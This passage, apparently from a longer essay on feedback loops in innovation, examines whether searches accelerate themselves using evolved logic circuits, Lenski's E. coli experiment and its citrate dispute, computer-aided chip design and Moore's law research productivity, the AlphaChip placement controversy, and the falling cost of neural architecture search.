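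Intermediate steps can save a search a lot of work. A padlock with eight dials of ten digits each has 100 million combinations, but if it clicked when the first four digits were right, a thief would need at most 10,000 tries for each half. If the second half repeated the first, the thief could reuse the same four digits and open it on the next try. In Arthur and Polak's program, the goals serve the same purpose as the click, and the stored components allow the reuse. An eight-digit adder made of eight full adders contains 72 NAND gates, far more than the program can combine in one step. But once the program has a three-digit adder and a full adder, it can wire them together to make a four-digit adder.

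Reuse therefore greatly reduces the search needed in some later rounds, and these reductions come in bursts. After the program found a circuit for OR, which is true if either input is true, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long periods in which little happened, followed by rapid bursts. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with adders for two, three and four digits fairly soon afterwards.

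But the bursts do not produce overall acceleration. Harsh (2011), in *Algorithmic Simulation in System Design and Innovation*, ran Arthur and Polak's code and confirmed that it produces complicated circuits. He had hoped to see progress speed up, as it does in many real technologies, but it clearly slowed as each run went on. He measured how close the circuits came to their goals, which doesn't capture how much more useful a bigger adder is. Progress still slowed when he gave more weight to circuits with more outputs, even when he doubled the weight for each extra output.

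Harsh's other experiments also suggest that reuse is important. When he stopped the program from storing partial solutions, it could build only on the basic parts and the goals it had fully met, and it failed to produce some relatively simple circuits. He also tried genetic programming, which breeds a population of designs by mixing parts of the better ones, but it never produced a full adder. Harsh thinks it failed mainly because it had no effective way to reuse solved circuits. However, his population had only 1,000 members, and research on similar problems suggested that he might need several hundred thousand or more, so his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reuse.

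*Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (Suyama and Sato, 2020) reports results from a modified version of the same program. Inventions arrived in a series of S-curves, rising quickly after the program found a key circuit and levelling off once it had exhausted that circuit's uses. This pattern fits both the bursts and the slowdown.

Suyama and Sato also let several searchers share their circuits. With one searcher, none of 20 runs met all 16 goals within 100,000 trials, but with eight, every run met them after 37,000 to 77,000 trials. Eight searchers still produced inventions less than eight times as fast as one, probably because none can build on a key circuit until one of them finds it. The economic model represents this kind of loss with a λ below 1.

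Other critics doubt how much the circuits can show about technology in general. *An -ology of technology*, Dan Gordon's 2010 review for Issues in Science and Technology, compares the program with earlier simulations that gave encouraging first results and then stalled. Gordon guessed that the program never went much beyond eight-digit adders. His guess may be a little unfair, since the list of goals stopped there, but Harsh's slowdown supports it. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that the model represents the designed object in more detail than rival models do, but doesn't deal with improvements in performance.

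The most serious limitation may be that people supplied the list of goals. Arthur and Polak already knew that full adders are useful for building larger adders. Harsh found that the order of the goals matters too. The program normally works on the next three unsolved goals, from easy to hard. When he let it work on all the goals at once, many took much longer or remained unsolved. So the search was shorter partly because people already knew a good route.

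### What decides whether a search speeds up

The growth equation from the previous section shows what would happen if McNerney and colleagues' technology contributed to its own improvement. If performance *A* is 1 divided by cost and γ is 1, the average gain per attempt is proportional to *A* to the power 1 − *d*. The exponent *p* is then 1 − *d* if the number of attempts per year stays fixed, 2 − *d* if it rises in proportion to *A*, and 3 − *d* if it rises with the square of *A*, roughly as in niplav's model.

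| Components that change together | Fixed attempts per year | Attempts rise with *A* | Attempts rise with *A*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight line (*p* = 0) | exponential (*p* = 1) | infinite at a finite date (*p* = 2) |
| 2 | slowing (*p* = −1) | straight line (*p* = 0) | exponential (*p* = 1) |
| 3 | slowing (*p* = −2) | slowing (*p* = −1) | straight line (*p* = 0) |

An AI agent that finds faster training methods and uses them to train its successor would belong in one of the two right-hand columns. But an improving searcher is not enough to produce acceleration. If each improvement requires three components to change together, even niplav's generous assumption produces only a straight line. The number of components that must change together plays the same role as the economic model's β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

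Reuse can shorten rounds without making the searcher more skilful. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models each attempt as a set of many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each component, the applicant can write a new version, which takes time and may turn out worse, or reuse the best version from the last few attempts, which takes no time. The better the old version is, the more likely the applicant is to reuse it.

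The outcome depends on how many past attempts the applicant considers. Below a certain number, good versions drop out of consideration too soon and the time per attempt stops falling, while above it attempts keep getting better and faster. This resembles Yudkowsky's reactor, where a small difference in the process completely changes the long-run result. But the speedup above the threshold is not explosive, because the time for the *n*th attempt falls in proportion to 1 divided by *n* to some power between 0 and 1. If the power is ½, the fourth attempt takes half as long as the first and the hundredth takes a tenth as long. For every power in that range, the total time grows without limit as attempts continue, so Ord's Zeno condition fails.

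Yin and colleagues tested the model on 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and on records of startup companies and terrorist attacks. The time between failures shrank as failures accumulated for those who eventually succeeded, but showed no significant trend for those who never did. The two groups' timing already differed by the second failure, although their first attempts had been about equally good. These results fit the model well. They don't show that reuse caused the difference, though, because the data record when people tried again but not which parts they reused.

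How much reuse helps also depends on the problems, because solving one makes the next easier only if the two have parts in common. Adders suit Arthur and Polak's program because a large adder repeats the structure of a small one. When Arthur and Polak replaced the hard goals with random functions of the same kind, the program often could not reach them from its usual intermediate circuits. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions.

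## Bacteria in Lenski's long-term evolution experiment

Unlike the searches in the previous section, which ran in spaces that researchers had built, natural selection is a search that nobody programmed. Random copying errors in DNA, called mutations, produce new variants, and the variants that multiply fastest become more common. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in separate flasks from a single ancestral strain, and the populations are still evolving.

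Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a new flask containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply 100-fold, or about 6.6 doublings (generations), before the glucose runs out. A round of the search, from a new mutation to its spread through the flask, takes far longer, often hundreds of generations. Every 500 generations (75 days), the researchers freeze samples of the bacteria, which they can later revive to compare with their descendants or to restart evolution from that point.

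*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) explains how the team measures fitness. Six of the populations carry a harmless mutation that makes their colonies white instead of red on a special plate. Researchers mix an evolved sample with a reference strain of the other colour, let the two compete for glucose, and count the colonies of each colour before and after. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold in a day while their ancestors multiply 50-fold, the evolved bacteria have doubled 7.2 times and the ancestors 5.6 times, which gives the evolved bacteria a fitness of 1.28.

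The experiment has since moved from Michigan to Texas and back. Barrick (2025) reports in *LTEE Updates* that the team restarted it in Michigan at generation 82,000 in September 2025 and had frozen samples from generation 82,500 by November.

### Gains that slow but do not stop

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski published the fitness curve for the first 50,000 generations in 2013. They compared a curve that levels off at a fitness of about 1.70 with a power law, which has no ceiling and resembles the falling costs in McNerney and colleagues' simulation. The power law fitted better. Even when they fitted it to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted the later ones. With *t* as the number of generations, its formula is

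fitness = (0.00515 × *t* + 1)^0.095

| Generation | Fitness on the fitted curve | Gain over the previous 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 0.457 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 0.098 |
| 30,000 | 1.62 | 0.061 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 0.045 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.035 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 0.030 |

By generation 50,000, fitness on this curve was rising about 150 times more slowly than at the start. Fitness would reach 2 after roughly 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers. In the growth equation, *p* is about −9.5, far lower than in any of the simulated searches.

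Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski explained the slowdown with a model based mainly on two effects: helpful mutations usually bring smaller benefits to bacteria that are already fitter, and they compete with each other. These bacteria don't exchange genes by mating, so if two good mutations arise in different cells, one of the two lineages usually dies out. In the first 2,000 generations, successful mutations brought large enough gains for fitness to rise in visible steps, as Lenski recounts in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). Later gains were smaller, so the rise looks smooth.

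To check whether fitness was still rising, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, since the other three no longer suited the standard test. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the curve with a ceiling. If anything, fitness gains are slowing a little less than the power law implies.

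The slowdown also depends on the environment. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* describes bacteria that evolved for 1,000 generations in an environment short of nitrogen rather than carbon. Their fitness there rose by 56%, a gain that took Lenski's populations at least 20,000 generations in their own environment. Bacteria that also spent 1,000 generations in Lenski's usual conditions showed no significant gain. A search that has nearly stalled on one problem can evidently still move quickly on another.

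### Populations with higher mutation rates

In several of the populations, the search itself changed when mutations damaged the machinery that repairs DNA. These bacteria, called mutators, made copying errors about 100 times as often. A mutator spreads when one of its extra mutations happens to be useful, because its descendants inherit both that mutation and the broken repair machinery. Selection can't favour a higher mutation rate for improvements that don't exist yet.

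Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested were mutators, and these three were the fittest at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The probability of this happening by chance at any one of these points is about 1 in 84. Over those 20,000 generations, the mutators' fitness rose by an average of 5.9% and that of the other six populations by 4.7%. A gap that small could easily be noise. It may also understate the mutators' advantage, since they were already fitter and had harder improvements left to find. But 100 times as many mutations clearly didn't bring close to 100 times as much progress, which in the economic model would mean a λ far below 1. Many of the extra beneficial mutations were presumably lost in competition with one another.

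Mutators also accumulate more harmful mutations. Lenski reports that about half of the twelve populations became mutators at some point, that they adapted only slightly faster, and that several later evolved lower mutation rates again. The speed-up was therefore temporary in some populations. It also didn't lead to further speed-ups, because a broken repair system doesn't help evolution find a better way of generating mutations.

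A change of this kind may even have harmed one population. In that population, a piece of DNA that copies itself into new places became unusually active and caused many large, disruptive mutations. The population had the lowest fitness of the nine and gained only 2.5% over the 20,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that the mutations left it with fewer ways to improve.

### The population that began to use citrate

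The most famous event in the experiment looked sudden. The flasks contain citrate, which Lenski included to help the bacteria take up iron. There are about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after 15 years, one flask became noticeably cloudier than the rest. Some of its bacteria had begun to live on citrate, and the population grew several-fold.

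Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, asked why citrate use took more than 31,000 generations to evolve. It might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. They could test this by restarting evolution from samples frozen at different points. Later samples should be more likely than early ones to produce citrate users if earlier mutations were needed, but equally likely if one rare mutation was enough.

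Bacteria from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount 2011) reports that no citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, the team tested 270 bacteria taken from different points in the population's history. Thirteen, all from generation 20,000 or later, gave rise to citrate users, though even in these the change was very rare.

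Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 genomes from the flask and found three stages:

1. **Preparation.** At least two earlier mutations made citrate use easier to evolve. One of them apparently arose before generation 15,000.
2. **First appearance.** By generation 31,500, a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters had been copied next to itself. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but normally keeps it switched off in the presence of oxygen. The copying placed this gene beside a switch that works in oxygen.
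3. **Refinement.** Further copying gave the bacteria more of these newly switched-on genes, and after about generation 33,000 the citrate users took over most of the flask.

The new ability was almost useless at first. When the team built the second-stage change into a prepared bacterium, it needed more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, but the bacteria were transferred every 24 hours. The change gave it an advantage of only 1% over bacteria without it. A prepared bacterium with many copies of the new gene arrangement grew well on citrate, while the original ancestor with the same copies grew poorly. This is good evidence that the earlier mutations helped bacteria use citrate.

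Later work identified part of the preparation. Some bacteria in the flask had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* traces this adaptation to a mutation in an enzyme that also affects how cells process citrate. The mutation happened to make weak citrate use worthwhile too. Once the bacteria were living mainly on citrate, the mutation became a handicap, and further mutations compensated for it.

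The slowdown in ordinary progress probably helped too. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that weak citrate users could have arisen at any time, but their success depended on their other genes and the competition. Early in the experiment, a lineage with a 1% advantage would have lost to lineages with much larger advantages. After 30,000 generations, large advantages had become rare, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve.

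So the jump in cloudiness followed years of genetic changes that nobody could see in the flask. Even the step from barely using citrate to living on it took about 1,500 generations, or seven and a half months.

Whether the innovation then sped up evolution is less clear. A larger population produces more mutations each day, and the citrate users also evolved a higher mutation rate within a few thousand generations. But the standard fitness test doesn't work for this population, so there is no comparable fitness curve. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* followed citrate users for another 2,500 generations, some of them with citrate as their only food. They adapted quickly in some respects, but many cells died and some populations seemed to become less fit. These results show no sign that one breakthrough set off a series of others.

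### The dispute over the 15-year wait

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait for citrate use was an artefact of Lenski's method. They either gave bacteria no food except citrate or transferred them once a week instead of once a day. With weekly transfers, the glucose ran out on the first day, and any bacteria that could use citrate could then grow for six days without competition. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, in as few as 12 generations.

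The figure of 12 generations exaggerates the contrast, because these bacteria spent most of their time starving, not dividing. The quickest strain took 19 days, which is still very short compared with 15 years. Lenski's own ancestral strain produced citrate users in six of 12 flasks within nine weeks, although they were weak and five of the six flasks contained glycerol instead of glucose.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues thought that daily transfers diluted away weak citrate users before they could benefit from their new ability. They also noted that a genetic defect in Lenski's strain makes it hard for cells to recover succinate, a useful molecule they export in exchange for citrate. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, likewise suggested that the delay might come from selection acting only in short daily pulses. Van Hofwegen and colleagues went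 further and concluded that no new genetic information had evolved, since the bacteria had only switched on genes they already had.

Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) reported Lenski's public response. He objected more to the interpretation than to the experiments. Bacteria that can live on citrate when oxygen is present have an ability their ancestors lacked. Quick success under other conditions doesn't explain why later bacteria outperformed earlier ones in replays under the same conditions. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, considered the argument more about semantics than science.

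The two sets of results are compatible. Van Hofwegen and colleagues make a convincing case that the conditions caused most of the delay, and the replays show that, under those conditions, the population's history affected its chances of evolving citrate use. Minnich and Hovde note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that none of the other flasks has produced citrate users in the 20 years since.

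### Evolution compared with deliberate redesign

Lenski's method prevents one of the main ways design search could speed itself up, which is for better designs to shorten each round of the search. Fitter bacteria finish the glucose sooner but then stop growing until the next transfer, so every population goes through about 6.6 generations a day however fit it is. The slowing fitness curve therefore shows how quickly improvements get harder to find when the rounds can't get shorter. It doesn't show whether the search would speed up if they could.

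Removing that limit probably wouldn't have changed much. If the number of generations per day had risen in proportion to fitness, *p* would have gone from −9.5 to −8.5, and progress would have slowed almost as sharply. For fitness to grow exponentially, each doubling of fitness would have had to make the search nearly 1,500 times as fast. These figures are specific to this measure of fitness and this environment, so they don't apply to software or chips.

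Unlike evolution in these flasks, people who redesign a search on purpose can produce more variants without keeping the harmful ones, combine good changes from separate lineages, and work on a better search method before it has produced any benefit. They can also change the test, as researchers did when they switched to conditions that favored even a weak ability to use citrate. The shortest waits for citrate use came after that switch, and no mutation in the bacteria had a comparable effect on the speed of the search.

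## Computer chips designed with the help of computers

Unlike Lenski's bacteria, chip designers can shorten the rounds of their own search. When a faster computer arrives, they can immediately use it to work on the chips for its replacement. They have done so for decades, which probably makes chip design the longest-running case of a product being used to design its successor.

The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a processor, the best-known measure of progress in chips, has doubled about every two years since 1971. This trend, known as Moore's law, is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with no acceleration or sudden jump.

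### How design software cuts the work

Designing a chip takes roughly four steps, and engineers often have to go back and repeat some of them:

1. Engineers write code that describes what the chip should do, and software translates it into logic gates. Without the software, they would have to draw the circuits themselves.
2. Layout software decides where each gate goes on the silicon and how the wires run between them. There are far too many possible layouts to try them all, so the software searches for a good one. A faster computer can try more layouts in a night.
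3. Simulation software calculates whether signals arrive on time, how much power the chip draws and whether neighbouring wires disturb each other.
4. Verification software runs the design through tests to catch mistakes. If a mistake gets through, the company has to pay for new masks, the stencils that print the circuits, and wait for new chips.

Engineers also reuse finished blocks from earlier chips, much as Arthur and Polak's program reused its circuits.

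The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), an industry planning document, estimated how much these methods save. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that the main chip of a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design, and would have cost $342 million with no new methods since 1993. ITRS's *Design* (2011) put the design cost for a portable consumer device at $25.7 million, compared with about $7.7 billion without the new methods. The estimated saving grew from 23-fold to 300-fold in ten years.

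These estimates are weakly supported. Design & Reuse, a trade website, reported that the ITRS cost chart drew on a single design from one company. Also, no company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable device; without the new methods, companies would have made simpler chips.

By these estimates, the tools became hundreds of times more effective, but the cost of a design still rose a little because the chips had become much more complicated. If each generation of chips has twice as many transistors, the same team has to handle twice as many per year to finish the next design in the same time. ITRS concluded that productivity had to more than double with each generation to keep design costs from rising exponentially.

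Some of the work also grew faster than the number of transistors. Smaller parts leak more current and interfere more with their neighbours, so engineers have more interactions to check. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many people verifying designs as creating them. ITRS estimated design time at "months or years" in both 2001 and 2011, so design rounds don't seem to have become much shorter.

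### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, they left out research that had little to do with chips. They then divided the total by the average income of men with at least four years of college. A firm that spends $10 million on research when such a man earns $20,000 counts as having 500 "effective researchers", whether the money goes to salaries or equipment.

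Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. A transistor count that doubles every two years has a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. If research effort in 1971 is set to 1, productivity that year was 35. By 2014 effort had risen to 18 while growth was still about 35%, so productivity was 35 ÷ 18, or 1.9. It had fallen by an average of 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have brought 18 times the growth rate, and the number of transistors would have been doubling every six weeks.

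This drop already includes the help researchers got from computers. Bloom and colleagues count the money spent on research, so if a dollar buys more computing or better design software, the benefit shows up as higher productivity. Computers made researchers more effective, but not fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress, so the industry made up the difference by spending more.

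### Why the loop did not speed up

An explosion is possible even when research productivity is falling, as long as the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. Here *r* is the number of times the technology doubles when research input doubles. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while yearly research effort doubled a little over four times. That gives an *r* of nearly 5, far above the threshold. Forethought similarly finds about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research input.

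An *r* above 1 leads to acceleration only if better chips bring a matching increase in research effort. If λ is 1 and β is 1/5 in the economic model from the section on mathematics, *r* is 5. If research effort had then stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, when it would have been growing by only 9% a year. If effort had instead risen in proportion to the number of transistors, as it would if the chips themselves did all the research, *p* would be 1.8 and growth would reach infinity in less than four years.

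Actual effort rose by about 7% a year, just enough to keep growth steady. Solomonoff imagined machines as full members of the research community, but real computers took over only parts of the job. They could calculate a layout overnight, while people still had to decide what to build, write the tests and track down the mistakes, so a thousandfold increase in computing power was not equivalent to having a thousand times more engineers.

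Design software also speeds up only some of the research behind Moore's law. Fitting more transistors onto a chip depends heavily on better manufacturing, and ITRS noted that the industry invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology.

Forethought expects the figure of 5 to fall as chips approach physical limits. It would also be lower for intellectual work alone, since past research budgets paid for laboratories and equipment as well. Forethought still estimates an about 65% chance that AI could make progress in chip technology accelerate, assuming that AI does all the intellectual work and regulation doesn't get in the way.

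### Disputes over the eighteenfold figure

The 18-fold rise depends a lot on what counts as research. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the rise shrank to eightfold. When they counted only Intel and its rival AMD, it was 352-fold, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Their January 2017 draft gave a figure of 75-fold. The returns to research, *r*, stay above 1 in all these versions, and are about 2.4 even with a 352-fold rise.

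Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried to explain away the entire rise. They started from the eightfold estimate and halved it, assuming that many semiconductor patents concern products such as solar cells. They divided the remaining fourfold rise by four, assuming that the most talented engineers had left for software. Finally, they halved the result, assuming that older, more bureaucratic firms waste half of their researchers' effort. On those assumptions, doubling the number of transistors had become twice as easy.

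They didn't believe this result, and offered it only to show how fragile the estimate is. Their point about talent has some merit. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing spending by wages already corrects for talent, because less talented researchers earn less. But pay often doesn't reflect talent. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate.

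In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong questions whether percentage growth is the right measure. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. He wasn't surprised that adding another 32 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers (the figure in the draft he was reading) as the first doubling. Using one set of data for both calculations, Guzey and colleagues found that research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each adds a fixed number.

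Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit. They study exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards, and they had already conceded that the title "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be more accurate. They also asked whether their critics really believed that as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Percentage growth is the better measure for judging a feedback loop, because an explosion requires the percentage rate to rise.

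The number of transistors may not be the right measure. Bloom and colleagues mention computing per watt and the cost of computing as alternatives, but chose transistor count because it is the original version of Moore's law. ITRS cites an old industry observation that the number of transistors rises exponentially while the usefulness of the product rises linearly. If that is right, the loop looks even weaker when measured by how useful the chips are to buyers.

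### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

More capable AI could change this by taking over work that still needs engineers. The best-known attempt is AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in *Nature* in 2021. They reported that it could produce layouts at least as good as human experts' in under six hours. AlphaChip helps lay out products including Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, so an AI system is helping to design hardware for later AI systems.

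AlphaChip places macros, the large blocks on a chip, such as memories. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues explain how it works in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). The program divides the chip into a grid, bundles the small components into clusters and puts the macros on the grid one at a time. Other software then positions the clusters and calculates a score from the length of the wires, how tightly the parts are packed and how crowded the wiring is. Over many attempts, AlphaChip learns which placements score well, a method called reinforcement learning. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises it for learning little from each attempt, since the score comes only at the end.

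AlphaChip can also train on earlier chips before it starts on a new one. With this pre-training, one round of design would directly reduce the work needed for the next.

The dispute began inside Google in 2022, when a group there claimed that simulated annealing, a much older method, did better. Simulated annealing moves blocks around at random and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout early on so that it doesn't get stuck. Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), objecting that Cheng's team had skipped the pre-training, used too little computing power, tested outdated chip technologies and possibly stopped the training too early, and that the study hadn't been peer reviewed.

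Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new study in late 2025. This time they used Google's pre-trained version, trained it for twice as long as Google suggested, ran more of it in parallel and also tested chip designs in a more modern technology. The table shows the results for one of Google's test designs and a version four times as large. Lower scores are better.

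| Method | Score, 133 macros | Hours | Score, 532 macros | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 55 | 0.707 | 189 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 11 | 0.693 | 10 |
| Commercial software | 0.946 | 0.02 | 0.992 | 0.08 |
| Human expert | 1.126 | – | 1.233 | – |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that AlphaChip would have run about 2.6 times as fast on Google's recommended set-up as it did on their hardware. Even at that speed, it would have taken about 21 and 73 hours. On another large design, AlphaChip scored slightly better than simulated annealing but again took much longer.

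The scores may be misleading. Among 30 good AlphaChip layouts, the score was almost unrelated to whether signals arrived on time in the finished design. Human layouts scored worst of those compared, but they often had the best timing in the full tests. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* recommends learning from experts' layouts what makes a layout good, because wire length is only one of many things that matter.

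The evidence on pre-training is mixed. Google researchers reported that a program starting from scratch needed five times as long to reach a good layout as a pre-trained one. Cheng and colleagues later found little difference on three versions of a small design. But on the design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed completely without pre-training and succeeded with it. So experience with earlier chips may help most on the hardest ones.

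Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. That suggests its engineers find it useful, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study by another group that had reproduced the original results, and Google had not fully released the code and data.

Even an instant placement tool would speed up only part of chip design. Suppose that a chip takes 100 weeks to design and that placing the macros takes five of them. Eliminating that step would save 5% of the design time. ITRS suggested as a rule of thumb that a week of design time is equivalent to about 1% of a chip's speed, so saving five weeks would be equivalent to making the chip about 5% faster.

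### Factories and machines

A finished design doesn't speed up anything until a factory has made the chips. ITRS says manufacturing takes weeks, but Forethought allows many months for printing a useful stock of new chips. A company can often send a new design straight to an existing factory. Smaller transistors, though, may require equipment makers to build new printing machines and chipmakers to install them and adapt their production lines, which takes further months. Making many more chips requires new factories, which take years to build.

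Suppose a round takes 21 months, with 12 months of design and nine months of factory work. If AI makes design twice as fast, the round takes 15 months. If it makes design ten times as fast, the round takes a little over ten. Even if design took no time, the factory work would still take nine months, so rounds could come at most about 2.3 times as often.

Forethought expects AI to shorten the physical delays as well, for example by finding faster ways to build factories. But someone still has to build the first of those factories with whatever machines and construction methods exist at the time.

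## Neural architecture search since 2016

The computation needed for a neural architecture search fell more than 40,000-fold between late 2016 and early 2018, without any matching acceleration in AI. This kind of search seems like it should have a tighter feedback loop than chip design, because a neural network can run the search for better neural networks, while a faster chip does only part of the work of designing its successor.

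A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the weights, which are numbers used in those calculations, but normally leaves the architecture fixed. The architecture is the number of layers, the calculation each one performs, and which layers feed into which. Until about 2017, human experts designed most of the best architectures for recognising images.

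*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides an automated search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that the program can propose, the search strategy determines which to try next, and performance estimation measures how good each one is.

### Propose, train, score, update

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started the modern wave of this research at Google. Their search strategy was a small neural network called the controller. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, where a round went like this:

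1. The controller writes a description of a network, one choice at a time. For each layer it picks, for example, a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels.
2. The program builds that network and trains it from scratch, going through the training images 50 times.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training.
4. It adjusts the controller so that choices that led to high accuracy become more likely.

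The program trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. After it had trained 12,800 networks, the best design, once enlarged, had an error rate of 3.65%. The best comparable human design had an error rate of 3.74%, though another version of it reached 3.46%.

Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, a building block for networks that process text one word at a time. They scored cells by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 60 is like guessing among 60 equally likely words. Their cell lowered the best perplexity from 66.0 to 62.4 and beat the LSTM, the standard human-designed cell.

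The controller improves during a search, but its trials don't take any less computation. Each candidate still has to be trained, and the program made the image networks two layers deeper after every 1,600 candidates.

### How the cost fell

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) reduced the computation needed by searching for small modules, called cells, instead of whole networks. Good human-designed networks often repeat the same motif, so they had the controller design two cells and stacked copies of them to make a full network, called NASNet. They could test cells in small networks with short training runs, then build larger networks from only the best ones. Zoph and Le's search had used about 42 GPU-hours per candidate, and this one used about 2.4, partly because its GPUs were newer.

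*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the NASNet search space but replaced the controller with evolution. The program keeps 100 trained networks. At each step, it picks 25 at random, copies the best of those with one random change, trains the copy and discards the oldest network. Evolution found good designs sooner than the controller did, but after 20,000 candidates the two methods' designs were about equally accurate. The resulting network, AmoebaNet, took at least as many GPU-days (one GPU running for one day) to find as NASNet.

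Weight sharing greatly reduced the computation needed for search. A normal search trains each candidate for hours, records its accuracy and discards the trained weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, instead built one large network that contains every candidate. Each possible calculation at each position has a single set of weights, shared by all the candidates that use it. Their program, ENAS, alternates between training these weights and training the controller, and trains only the final choice from scratch. This makes candidates quick to test, but the shared weights may not suit every candidate.

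Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, give rough figures for the time saved in evaluating candidate architectures. Fully training a candidate for CIFAR-10 took about four GPU-hours. Stopping the weaker candidates early cut the average to 19 minutes, and sharing weights cut it to about 48 seconds.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller altogether. At each connection, their program runs all the possible calculations at once and blends the results. Each calculation *i* has an adjustable score *a*ᵢ, and its share of the blend is

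share of *i* = exp(*a*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(*a*) over all the calculations)

The program gives each candidate calculation a score and converts the scores into shares of the output. Three calculations with equal scores each get a third, while scores of 1, 0 and −1 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the shares change smoothly, the program can work out which small adjustment would reduce the error instead of trying separate designs. It adjusts the weights on one half of the training images and the scores on the other half, and at the end keeps the calculations with the largest shares. When Liu and colleagues adjusted both together on all the images, the result was worse than random search.

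| Method | Published | Hardware and search time | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | November 2016 | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | July 2017 | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet | February 2018 | 450 GPUs, about 7 days | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | February 2018 | 1 GPU, 11.5 hours | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | June 2018 | 1 GPU, four one-day runs | 4 | 2.76% |

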